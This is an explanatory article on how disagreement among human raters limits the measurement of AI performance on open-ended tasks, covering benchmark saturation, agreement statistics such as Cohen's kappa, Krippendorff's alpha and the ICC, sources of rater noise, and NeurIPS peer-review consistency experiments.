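# How human rater disagreement limits measuring AI performance on open-ended tasks

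## Why does measuring AI now depend on human judgements of quality?

A benchmark is a standardized test for AI systems. Researchers run every system on the same set of tasks and publish the scores, which developers, customers and regulators use to compare systems and follow progress. Most systems tested today are language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write documents and carry out work on a computer. Traditionally, a computer could also score the tests, because each task had an answer that settled whether the system was right. But the best models now get close to full marks on many of these tests, and much of the work people want from AI, such as reports and advice, has no such answer. Somebody has to read and judge that work, and competent judges often disagree.

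### Tasks with and without an answer key

A sum or a multiple-choice question has one right answer, which its author can record in advance. Many different programs can do the same job, but a programmer can write tests that check a program's output against what the job requires, and any program that passes counts as correct. Two people who mark the same answer against the same key or tests should give it the same mark. The key or tests may contain mistakes. *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports OpenAI's conclusion that SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, is no longer reliable for the strongest models, partly because many of its items have flaws. But one person can point out such a mistake and another can confirm it.

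A law firm might want to know whether an AI system could write a memo advising a client on whether it can leave a supply contract early. One good memo might be long and cautious, another short and decisive. Writing the memo is an open-ended task, meaning one with many acceptable answers and no key that settles which is best. Evaluators have to rely on preferences, rubrics or live comparison for such tasks, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026).

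Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives the distinction a mathematical form. Call the prompt X and the desired output Y. H(Y) stands for the uncertainty about the output before anyone has seen the prompt, and I(X;Y) for the part of that uncertainty which the prompt removes. Majumdar defines a task's "reliability ceiling" as

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

and proves that no model can exceed it, whatever its size. For a sum, the prompt removes all the uncertainty and R* is 1. For other tasks there is a shortfall:

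1 − R* = δr + δu

Here δr is uncertainty that more information would remove, and δu is uncertainty that remains because the best output depends on taste, culture or the reader. Majumdar says medical diagnosis has only δr, since further tests could settle the diagnosis, while creative writing and open-ended advice have δu. The memo probably has some of each. The full correspondence between the two companies might show which clause applies, but not whether a blunt recommendation is better advice than a guarded one.

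The formula is more useful for thinking about tasks than for measuring them, because there is no obvious way to calculate δu for legal memos. The boundary is also less clear in practice. For example, a doctor who has to decide today, without the further tests, is making a judgement that colleagues may dispute.

### How people grade a memo

To find out how good the AI's memo is, the law firm needs raters, people who score or compare pieces of work. Expert raters work in the field, in this case as contracts lawyers, while crowd raters come from a general pool and need not work in the field. The raters whose judgements count towards an evaluation are its panel.

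Suppose three lawyers on the panel give the memo 5, 6 and 9 out of 10. The firm will usually want a single number, called a pooled label. The average is 6.7 and the median is 6, so the result depends on the method. The firm also needs a human baseline, which is the human work or scores it compares the AI with. This could be a memo on the same question by one of its own lawyers. The choice of memo matters because beating a trainee's first draft is a smaller achievement than beating a partner's finished advice.

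Grading comes in three main formats. The panel can score each memo on a scale, as above, which is simple but assumes that one lawyer's 6 means the same as another's. In a head-to-head comparison, each rater instead reads two memos, ideally without knowing who wrote them, and picks the better one. The firm then reports a win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one side's work. This figure can depend heavily on how the firm counts ties. If the AI wins 40 comparisons out of 100, loses 40 and ties 20, its win rate is 40% when only outright wins count, 50% when a tie counts as half a win, and 60% when the firm reports "wins or ties". Head-to-head comparisons also don't show whether either memo was good enough to send.

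The remaining format is a rubric, a written list of criteria, often weighted. The firm might award three points for finding the termination clause, two for stating the notice period and one for plain language. Epoch AI, a research group that builds and runs AI tests, describes a benchmark called APEX-Agents that uses rubrics for corporate law, consulting and investment banking. Its criteria can be as specific as whether the answer identifies a particular contract clause. A rubric makes an open-ended task look more like one with an answer key, but somebody had to choose and weight the criteria, and another lawyer might have chosen differently.

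Researchers have long looked for ways to avoid paying people to judge answers. *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests, lists two older substitutes. One counts the words an answer shares with a reference text, which tends to fail when two texts say the same thing in different words. The other computes a similarity score, which lacks a language model's knowledge of the world. Many evaluators now use an AI judge, a language model that grades the answers. Even so, *QQJ* (2026) describes human judgement as the reference standard for open-ended work, but notes that agreement between raters is often limited on nuanced or creative tasks.

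### Saturation

Tests with answer keys are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but they now saturate quickly, meaning the best systems score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a field in which researchers create and solve new benchmarks with "clockwork regularity".

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, have risen sharply. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro led other models with 31%. By June 2026 it was reporting 88% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a revised version of the tier, and in September OpenAI announced 98% for GPT-6 Astra. Older tests are dropping out of use. Several models score above 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment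 of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU score reported for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, set out to measure how common this is. They went through 61 documents that major AI developers released between January 2022 and November 2025, added tests from widely cited papers, and filtered the results down to 60 text-only benchmarks with usable leaderboards. For each one they took the gap between the best score and the fifth-best, and compared it with the gap that chance could produce:

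R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

The two scores are s₁ and s₅, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them, a measure of how much that difference would vary by chance. S, the saturation index, runs from near 0, when the top models are clearly apart, to 1, when they are indistinguishable. The study discounts test size by using its square root, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as having 100. If the best model scores 90% on that test and the fifth scores 80%, SE is 5 percentage points, R is 2 and S is about 0.02. If the fifth model scores 88% instead, S rises to about 0.8, which the study classes as high saturation.

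By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Keeping the questions secret did not visibly reduce saturation, but only eight of the tests were private, so this comparison is weak. Requiring written answers instead of multiple choice made no difference either. Tests compiled by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced tests of similar age. Tests with more questions were also less saturated, though this is partly because of the formula, in which more questions make SE smaller and R larger.

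The index measures how close the top models' scores are to each other, not how high they are. Akhtar and colleagues call clustering below the highest achievable score "stagnation", and concede that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation. When Majumdar applied the index to writing tests, most had top scores well below the maximum, and all but one showed high saturation, whereas the highly saturated mathematics tests all had near-perfect top scores. Majumdar takes the low top scores in writing as a sign of δu, the part of a task that depends on the reader. That may be right, but noisy grading could produce the same pattern, and leaderboard scores are not enough to tell which explanation is correct. Either way, an open-ended task that replaces a saturated exam will not necessarily separate the best models.

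### The benchmark ceiling

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that as models improve, the useful part of any test shrinks to its hardest questions, which very few people can write or judge.

Their model treats a score as a noisy signal. It equals a system's true quality, plus any systematic bias (for example, because the questions leaked into training data), plus random error, which grows as the test loses its power to tell systems apart. That power is a weighted sum of contributions from the individual questions, and each question contributes

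φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far the question has leaked or developers have tuned their systems towards it. The function φ has a single peak where θ equals c. In other words, a question that every leading model passes contributes little, and so does one that they all fail. As c rises, a fixed test loses its informative questions from the easy end upwards. Replacements have to be as hard as the new frontier, and Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing them climbs faster and faster with difficulty.

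Their examples include weighing conflicting evidence to reach an unusual diagnosis and applying a legal doctrine to facts with no direct precedent. When specialists disagree about the right answer, several of them have to deliberate before anyone can write it down. The answer key for the hardest exam questions may therefore be a pooled expert opinion, which makes grading an exam less distinct from grading a memo.

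The evidence for scarcity comes from micro1, a platform that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, most of whom earn more per hour there than in their main job. This premium was about 28 percentage points higher for workers on the hardest quarter of tasks than for those on the easiest quarter, after controlling for field, credentials and experience. This is decent evidence that difficult expert work costs more, but not that the cost accelerates as AI improves, which the model assumes from the outset. Questions that are hard for AI also don't always require an eminent specialist to write them.

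### Harder tests that a computer can still mark

In a May 2026 podcast on whether benchmarks are doomed, Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI accepted that good tests now cost much more to build, but argued that they are still practical because knowing what AI can do is also becoming more valuable. Adamczewski's example was MirrorCode. A model receives the documentation for an existing program and a working copy whose source code it cannot see, and has to write a new program that behaves identically. A computer checks whether the two programs match, and the designers can make the test harder by choosing larger programs. But models had already completed many of the tasks before MirrorCode's release, including one based on a program of about 16,000 lines.

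Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declares obsolete the benchmarks built from short, text-only, easily graded tasks on which human experts beat AI. It proposes giving up one of these features at a time. In one informal trial, staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models to find the step in the manual where each part first appears. The best models scored around 40%, although writing the task required no elite expert. This counts against Esposito and Zhang's account of where hard questions come from, but such tasks may not stay hard for long. The newsletter tentatively groups the ARC-AGI puzzles with them, and OpenAI has since reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

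Another option is to set problems that no human has solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 open mathematics problems in which a computer checks each proof. At launch, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while four other models solved none, so a hard test with checkable answers is still possible. But the test still depends on human opinion, because the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose the problems for their significance and difficulty, an approach Epoch AI itself calls "highly subjective". Epoch AI also relied on mathematicians' opinions to rank the importance of a related set of unsolved problems, according to its *About FrontierMath*.

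Researchers can also try to get more information from old tests. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment on 16 models that used only questions the models had answered correctly. An AI judge compared different models' working on the same questions. Its comparisons predicted performance on harder questions with about a fifth of the error of a baseline that used only the saturated scores. The method was unreliable in mathematics and science, where it failed to beat that baseline in four of ten periods. It also relies on judgements of quality, because the answers were all correct and the useful information was in the working.

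So the reply to Esposito and Zhang works for tasks a computer can check, though this is getting more expensive, but it doesn't work for tasks like the law firm's memo. For those, Epoch AI recommends accepting outputs that are hard to grade and borrowing the ways professions already judge their own members. The precedent is the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students'. Two recent tests of paid work, OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, also use human graders. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance jobs, and its graders decide whether the customer would probably have accepted the AI's version. When Burnham discussed it in May, many failures were glaring, such as an unrecognizable blob in place of a Superman logo, which leaves raters little to disagree about. Burnham expected finer judgements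 to be harder, and raters face them once AI work becomes roughly as good as a professional's.

Suppose two law firms each ask two senior lawyers to compare an AI's memo with a colleague's on 100 client questions. At one firm, the lawyers agree on every question and prefer the AI's memo on 50. At the other, they disagree on every question, so each memo always gets one vote. Both firms report a 50% win rate for the AI. At the first, this means both lawyers thought the AI wrote the better memo half the time. It is unclear what the same score means at the second, where the lawyers never agreed on which memo was better.

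## How is disagreement between raters measured?

The two law firms reported the same win rate, but the lawyers at one firm agreed on all 100 questions and those at the other agreed on none. Percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement, is therefore 100% at the first firm and 0% at the second. With more than two raters, evaluators can average the percentage across all pairs.

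Most panels fall between these extremes, where the figure is harder to interpret because raters can agree often without judging cases the same way. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a section of a medical statistics textbook by Bland, gives an invented example. Of 100 cases, Observer A answers "yes" for 20 and "no" for 80. Observer C answers "no" every time. They agree on 80% of cases, although C's answers contain no information about any of them. Observer B also agrees with A on 80% of cases, but picks out half of A's "yes" cases.

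### Cohen's kappa

The usual remedy is chance-corrected agreement, meaning agreement beyond what raters would reach by judging at random with the same overall frequencies. For two raters who sort the same items into categories, the standard measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they do no better than chance, and negative when they do worse. In Bland's example it is 0.37 for A and B but 0 for A and C.

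Suppose two lawyers each pass or fail 100 memos and agree on 90 of them. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Mostly good memos | Mixed memos |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 85 | 45 |
| Both fail | 5 | 45 |
| Only the first lawyer passes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second lawyer passes | 5 | 5 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the mostly good batch, each lawyer passes 90 memos and fails 10. Two people who did this at random would both pass 81% of the memos (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so chance agreement is 82%. The lawyers beat chance by 8 percentage points out of a possible 18, which gives 0.44. In the mixed batch, each lawyer passes half the memos, so chance agreement is 50%. They beat chance by 40 points out of a possible 50, which gives 0.80.

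The same 90% agreement therefore means different things in the two batches. In the mostly good batch, each lawyer failed ten memos, and the other lawyer agreed on only five of them. This is a poor result if the firm wants to stop bad memos from reaching clients. In the mixed batch, each lawyer failed 50 memos, and the other lawyer agreed on 45 of them.

But the lower kappa doesn't prove that the lawyers in the first batch were worse at their job. Bland gives a formula for what happens when each rater independently reaches the correct verdict with probability q, and a share p of the items deserve a pass:

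κ = p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)² + p(1 − p)]

If both lawyers are right 95% of the time, they will agree on about 90% of memos in any batch. Their kappa will be 0.81 if half the memos deserve a pass, but only 0.45 if 95% do. So equally accurate raters could have produced both columns of the table. This calculation assumes that every memo has a correct verdict, which is doubtful for an open-ended task, but it shows that kappa depends on the mix of items as well as on the raters.

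Kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree, if nearly all outputs get the same score. This is common in AI evaluation, because most of a good system's outputs pass. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of AI summaries of court rulings, reports 78.6% exact agreement on one quality scale, with no two scores more than a point apart, but a kappa of −0.11. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on one attribute for all 14 AI models they scored, yet the reported kappa is 0.00. That figure is a placeholder, because kappa's formula divides zero by zero when every score is identical.

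Some researchers use coefficients that are less sensitive to lopsided labels. Bennett's S assumes that random raters would use every category equally often. For pass-or-fail judgements it equals 2pₒ − 1, which is 0.80 for both batches of memos. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, giving 0.88 for the mostly good batch and 0.80 for the mixed one, which reverses kappa's ranking. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) uses AC1 instead of kappa because its test sets are deliberately skewed. This avoids a misleadingly low figure, but AC1 can be high even when raters agree poorly on the rare label, which may be the one that matters, such as "dangerous". Publishing the four counts is safer because readers can calculate any of these coefficients from them.

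### Scales and larger panels

Cohen's kappa treats a 5 against a 6 as no better than a 1 against a 10. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses:

κw = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼoᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼeᵢⱼ)

In this formula, oᵢⱼ is the share of items that the first rater scored i and the second scored j, eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and wᵢⱼ is the penalty for that pair of scores. Linear weights are proportional to the distance between the scores. Quadratic weights are proportional to the square of that distance, so a four-point gap gets 16 times the penalty of a one-point gap.

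Weighted kappa suits two raters who use ordered categories, but the categories must be ordered by quality. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a scale on which "below target" and "above target" are opposite kinds of failure. A scale from "too cautious" to "too bold" would likewise have opposite failures at its ends, with the best memos in the middle.

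Panels often have more than two members, and not everyone rates everything. Krippendorff's alpha can handle both complications, and works for categories, ordered scales and numerical scores:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. The size of each disagreement is defined to suit the type of data. In the mostly good batch, the lawyers disagree on 10% of memos, compared with the 18% expected by chance, which gives about 0.44, or 0.45 after alpha's correction for small samples. Fleiss's kappa also works for larger panels, but it requires the same number of ratings for every item, as James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures.

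Alpha is also sensitive to lopsided labels, which are common in safety tests, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percentage agreement as well.

For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, start from a model in which each score is the sum of four parts:

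x = μ + r + c + v

μ is the average score, r is how far this item's true quality lies above or below it, c is the rater's general leniency or severity, and v is everything else, which the model treats as random noise. Writing σ² for the variance of each part, there are two main versions of the coefficient:

ICC for absolute agreement = σr² / (σr² + σc² + σv²)

ICC for consistency = σr² / (σr² + σv²)

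The consistency version leaves out differences in leniency. Both versions describe a single rater's scores. Separate versions for the average of a panel's scores usually give higher values. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) lists ten forms and recommends that researchers specify which one they used.

### When one rater always scores a point lower

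Suppose one lawyer gives five memos 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 out of 10, and a stricter colleague gives the same memos 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. They rank the memos in the same order, with the same gaps between scores, but never give the same memo the same score.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 |
| ICC for consistency | 1.00 |
| ICC for absolute agreement | 0.83 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, for numerical scores | 0.80 |
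| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.80 |
| Percentage agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.19 |

These values are all correct. The firm can ignore the gap between the lawyers' scores if it only wants to know which memo is best and both lawyers read every memo. The gap matters if the firm sets a pass mark. With a pass mark of 7, the lenient lawyer would send three memos to clients and the strict one only two. The gap also matters if the lawyers read different memos. If the strict lawyer graded only the AI's memos and the lenient one only those written by people, the AI would have a one-point disadvantage.

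Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating both versions of the ICC, because a consistency value well above the absolute agreement value is a sign that some raters are more lenient than others, which a correlation alone can't show.

### What counts as good agreement?

Many papers describe their coefficient with a word. On the most widely used scale, which dates from 1977, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". These boundaries are conventions, and no calculation shows that labels become fit for use at 0.61. A kappa of 0.50 is "moderate" on the 1977 scale but "weak" on the one in *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, a review of statistical methods. Koo and Li call an ICC of 0.70 "moderate", but a kappa of 0.70 is "substantial" on the 1977 scale.

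In a 2012 guide for health researchers, McHugh proposes stricter limits and considers any kappa below 0.60 inadequate. McHugh argues that when two raters disagree, only one can be correct, so 80% agreement means that 20% of the data are wrong. This makes some sense for a laboratory test with a definite result, although two raters can still agree on the wrong answer. It doesn't work for the memos, where two lawyers may disagree because both verdicts are defensible.

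The words also suggest more precision than most studies have. Bland's formula for the standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.12 to 0.77 around the kappa of 0.44. That interval extends from "slight" to "substantial" on the 1977 scale, even though the lawyers rated 100 memos.

Coefficients from different tests aren't directly comparable either, even when researchers use the same formula. Kappa depends on how common each label is, as in the memo example, and the ICC depends on how much the items differ. Suppose the lawyers are equally lenient and the random noise in their ratings has a variance of 1. If the true quality of the memos has a variance of 4, the ICC is 0.80. If the firm keeps only its best memos and that variance falls to 0.5, the ICC drops to 0.33, even though the lawyers are as careful as before. The ICC could also drop when evaluators compare only the leading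 AI systems, whose outputs may be similar in quality.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 AI judges with the reference labels of three tests. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.49 on MT-Bench, where the labels are experts' preferences between two answers, and 0.88 on each of the other two. The tests set different tasks and have different labels, so it would be wrong to call the model a "moderate" judge based on one test and "almost perfect" based on another. The study also reports that the model matched 85% of MT-Bench labels, and attributes the gap between this figure and the kappa to chance agreement. Chance explains only part of the gap, because the 85% excludes comparisons that the experts called a tie.

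### Which items do raters dispute?

A coefficient summarizes a whole set of items, so it can't show whether disagreement is spread evenly across them or concentrated in a few. Bland reprints a study in which ten therapists watched recordings of family discussions and classified 40 statements as made in the role of "adult", "parent" or "child". Fleiss's kappa was 0.43 across all the statements, but the therapists agreed unanimously on eight of them and split four, four and two on another.

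This matters for AI evaluation because the disputed items may have something in common. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), three PhD students, a group of crowd workers and 13 language models independently classified texts from 14 political science studies. The texts that divided the students also tended to divide the crowd workers and the models, which suggests the texts or the instructions were ambiguous. If the lawyers' disputes were all about memos on one kind of clause, the firm could clarify its instructions for that clause or report those memos separately. James recommends publishing the agreement coefficient together with a measure of the labels' spread.

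### Agreement as a gatekeeper

Researchers often treat labels as "ground truth" for training and testing AI if the raters' kappa is above some threshold. In *Beyond Agreement*, Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025) argue that educational researchers rely too heavily on this check when they label data such as students' written answers or a tutor's moves in a conversation. Raters may disagree because an answer has more than one reasonable interpretation, and may agree because they share a bias or apply a shallow rule. For example, lawyers told to grade memos by length would agree almost perfectly, but their scores would not be a valid measure of the quality of the legal advice.

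The paper suggests five ways to supplement agreement. One is to replace scores with head-to-head comparisons. In experiments by Henkel and Hills, this raised alpha from 0.66 to 0.80 for short reading-comprehension answers and from 0.70 to 0.78 for reading aloud. But alpha still measures agreement, and scoring and comparing are different tasks. The 13% improvement in accuracy on the short answers is better evidence that comparisons help.

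Raters can also give an item several labels. For a possibly toxic message, they might separately record whether it contains offensive words and how it would sound coming from a member of the group it mentions. Using several labels did not always increase agreement, but the labels matched the outputs of existing toxicity classifiers more closely. This is weak support for the method, because such classifiers also learn from human labels.

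Another option is to check labels against expert judgement. In one project, two experts independently reviewed examples where language models disagreed with the original labels, then discussed their differences. Their kappa rose from 0.486 before the discussion to 0.851 after it. But people who discuss a case until they reach consensus will naturally agree more, so the increase doesn't show that the new labels are more accurate.

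The remaining proposals test scores and labels against evidence other than the raters' judgments. Predictive validity means checking whether scores predict another measure of the same skill. Thomas and colleagues describe a study of trainee tutors who answered both written and multiple-choice questions. The correlation with multiple-choice results was 0.42 when people graded the written answers and 0.48 when Google's LearnLM did. Both correlations are modest, and with only 88 trainees, the difference between them is too small to show that LearnLM was the better grader. "Close-the-loop" validity means checking whether using the labels improves learning. In one study, students mastered more when their tutors had an AI assistant built around expert teaching strategies, but the researchers did not test whether the individual strategies they had labelled were responsible. Thomas and colleagues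 found no case in educational AI where researchers had confirmed the value of labels in a new setting, and explain that such studies are expensive.

The case against treating agreement as proof of quality is convincing, but agreement still matters. If two lawyers' scores for the same memos were unrelated, at least one set would be a poor measure of the quality both lawyers were meant to judge. The fixed threshold is the weaker part of current practice. With a cut-off of 0.60, evaluators would reject the labels for the mostly good memos and accept those for the mixed ones, although equally accurate lawyers could have produced both. A fixed threshold also gives evaluators a reason to drop the disputed memos, or to replace a difficult question about the quality of the advice with an easier one about its format.

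## Why do competent raters disagree?

When a law firm's panel disagrees about a memo, the best response depends on the reason. One lawyer may have been tired and might give a different score tomorrow. The lawyers may have understood the task differently, perhaps because nobody told them whether the client had legal training. Or they may agree on the task but have different standards. For example, one may want a memo to cover every risk, while another wants a clear recommendation.

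The firm can test each explanation. It can check for inconsistency by asking the same lawyer to score the same memo again, and for an unclear task by clarifying the instructions and seeing whether disagreement falls. To check for different standards, it can give the same instructions to panels from different backgrounds, such as one of lawyers and one of clients. If the members of each panel agree with each other but the two panels disagree, the groups probably value different things.

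*Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the rater. These sources can combine, and the paper gives the example of ambiguous language that people from different groups interpret differently.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein treat a judgement as a measurement, with the human mind as the instrument. Bias is the average error, and noise is the unwanted variability between judgements that should be identical. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give the book's two main equations:

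mean squared error = bias² + noise²

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

System noise is the total noise among people who judge the same cases. Level noise comes from some raters being stricter than others, like the lawyer who always scored a point lower. Pattern noise depends on the combination of rater and case. For example, two lawyers may give the same average score, but one marks down blunt memos and the other cautious ones. Occasion noise is the variation in one person's judgements of the same work at different times, for example because of fatigue. In the second equation, occasion noise is part of pattern noise.

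Suppose level noise on the firm's panel is 0.6 points and pattern noise is 0.8. System noise is then 1 point, because the squares add (0.36 + 0.64 = 1). Correcting perfectly for each lawyer's strictness would still leave 0.8 points of noise. In the model behind the intraclass correlation, c is level noise, and v includes both pattern and occasion noise.

These categories describe the form of a disagreement, not its cause. Occasion noise is a rater's own inconsistency, but an unclear instruction and a difference in standards can produce identical scores. Suppose the instructions ask for a "complete" memo. A lawyer who thinks this means discussing every clause will mark down short memos, and so will a lawyer who understands the instruction as intended but dislikes short memos. If most of the memos are short, either lawyer will look strict overall, which is level noise. If only a few are short,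 the same habit will appear as pattern noise.

Level noise, meaning differences in how lenient raters are, was a small part of the disagreement in HealthBench, a medical test in which physicians decide whether an AI's answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. They found that leniency explained 2.4% of the variance and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. They attribute the remaining 81.8% to pattern and occasion noise, but this is too high, because their model has no term for the individual case and so the remainder includes real differences in whether answers met the criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and nearly every case had two graders. With two graders and yes-or-no decisions, the variance due to disagreement is half the disagreement rate,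 or about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. Disagreement of all kinds therefore probably accounts for about 60% of the variance, compared with 2.4% for leniency alone.

The pattern is similar in research funding. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, examined 134,991 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders and measured how far each score was from the average for its application. Stable reviewer tendencies explained only 3.1% of the variation in these distances, while the applications explained 24.1% and 55.2% was unexplained. The distances ignore whether a score was above or below the average, so they don't directly measure level noise. But the result suggests that a funder couldn't remove most of the disagreement by dismissing a few eccentric reviewers.

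### Rating the same work twice

No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so its data can't be used to separate pattern noise from occasion noise. In studies where people have repeated their judgements, their consistency varies widely. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a study in which pathologists re-examined biopsies months after first diagnosing them. They gave the same diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of early cancers that had not spread, but only 53% of samples with abnormal cells that weren't cancer. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a separate study of many pathologists in which agreement on such borderline samples was 48%. The two studies measured agreement differently, but much of the apparent disagreement between pathologists may arise because individual pathologists are inconsistent.

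A grader who can't reproduce their own scores is unlikely to match a colleague's. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024), an instructor and undergraduate graders each scored the same students' answers twice, about ten weeks apart. The weighted kappa between the instructor's two sets of scores was 0.82. The undergraduates were less consistent, with 95% confidence intervals for kappa of 0.67 to 0.82 for one of the best and 0.46 to 0.68 for the worst.

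Disagreement can also come mainly from stable differences between raters, rather than from each rater's inconsistency. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how alike two AI responses were on a five-point scale. When raters saw a pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, their ratings never changed by more than one point. But the correlation between different raters was only 0.69 for form and 0.45 for meaning. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one point is a generous margin on a five-point scale, but they are consistent with each rater having a fairly stable view that the others don't share. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) likewise found, in a case study, that disagreement came largely from stable tendencies of individual raters, and that certain pairs consistently agreed or disagreed.

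### Clarifying the task

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of instructions in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, and varied only the instructions.

| Instructions | Percentage agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
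| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not help, but the detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement. The guidelines contained one view of hate speech, and the third group applied it whether or not they shared it, so the result doesn't mean that the other groups had misunderstood the question. Röttger and colleagues explain that such guidelines are useful for a company that wants moderators to enforce its policy, but not for a researcher who wants to know what people find hateful. So when clearer instructions reduce disagreement, either the raters had been unsure what the evaluator wanted or the evaluator has overruled their standards. The firm could ask its lawyers which happened.

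Raters may also disagree because the task leaves out information they need. In a separate exercise, physicians marked which HealthBench prompts lacked context or used ambiguous wording, and which involved real medical uncertainty. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases with missing context or ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Where the only uncertainty was medical, they disagreed on 13.4%, which would be surprising if physicians disagreed mainly because medical knowledge is limited. But nobody tested whether adding the missing context would reduce disagreement, and the categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

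Better instructions may not settle matters of taste. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines cases, drawn from two datasets, in which people preferred different AI responses. In some, the prompt was vague and each response answered a reasonable interpretation of it. In others, raters differed over the level of detail, the organization of the response, or which of two refusals was better. A more precise prompt would probably settle the first kind of dispute. An evaluator could also settle the others by prescribing a length and format, but the raters' preferences would stay the same.

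### Two committees, the same papers

Experts also disagree about human work. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice measured this by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment as program chairs, revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the larger 2021 experiment, in which the organizers randomly divided each duplicated paper's reviewers between the two copies without telling them that a second copy existed.

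| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Split decisions expected by chance | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

In both years, about half the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. The 2021 figures slightly understate disagreement because they count as agreements 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews. Without those, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers. Some authors also replied more fully to the committee that gave them better scores, which may have affected the result.

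The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021, one committee recommended 29 papers for a talk or other special attention and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Raters comparing the best AI systems could disagree in a similar way, since they may agree on which work is poor but not on which good work is best.

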